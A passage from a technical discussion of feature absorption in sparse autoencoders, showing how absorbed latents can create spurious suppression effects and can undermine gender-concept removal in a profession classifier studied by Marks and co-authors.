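$$f_2 \cdot (f_1 - \delta f_2) = -\delta$$

The SAE's encoder causes this effect, although it looks as though the model suppresses Asia whenever India is present. The model itself represents both features at full strength. If the earlier component is an India latent from another SAE that has absorbed an amount $\delta'$ of Asia, the effect becomes $\delta' - \delta$, which is zero when the two SAEs have absorbed equal amounts and can otherwise be positive or negative.

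The same problem affects concept removal. Marks and his co-authors had removed gender information from a profession classifier by switching off the SAE latents that a person judged to be about gender. Marks considers this kind of human selection a fairer test of SAEs than sparse probing. If a latent for "actress" had absorbed the gender direction, switching off the general gender latents would leave the gender information in the "actress" latent. The classifier could still use gender for such words, and someone inspecting the list of removed latents would not see why. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well in this task.
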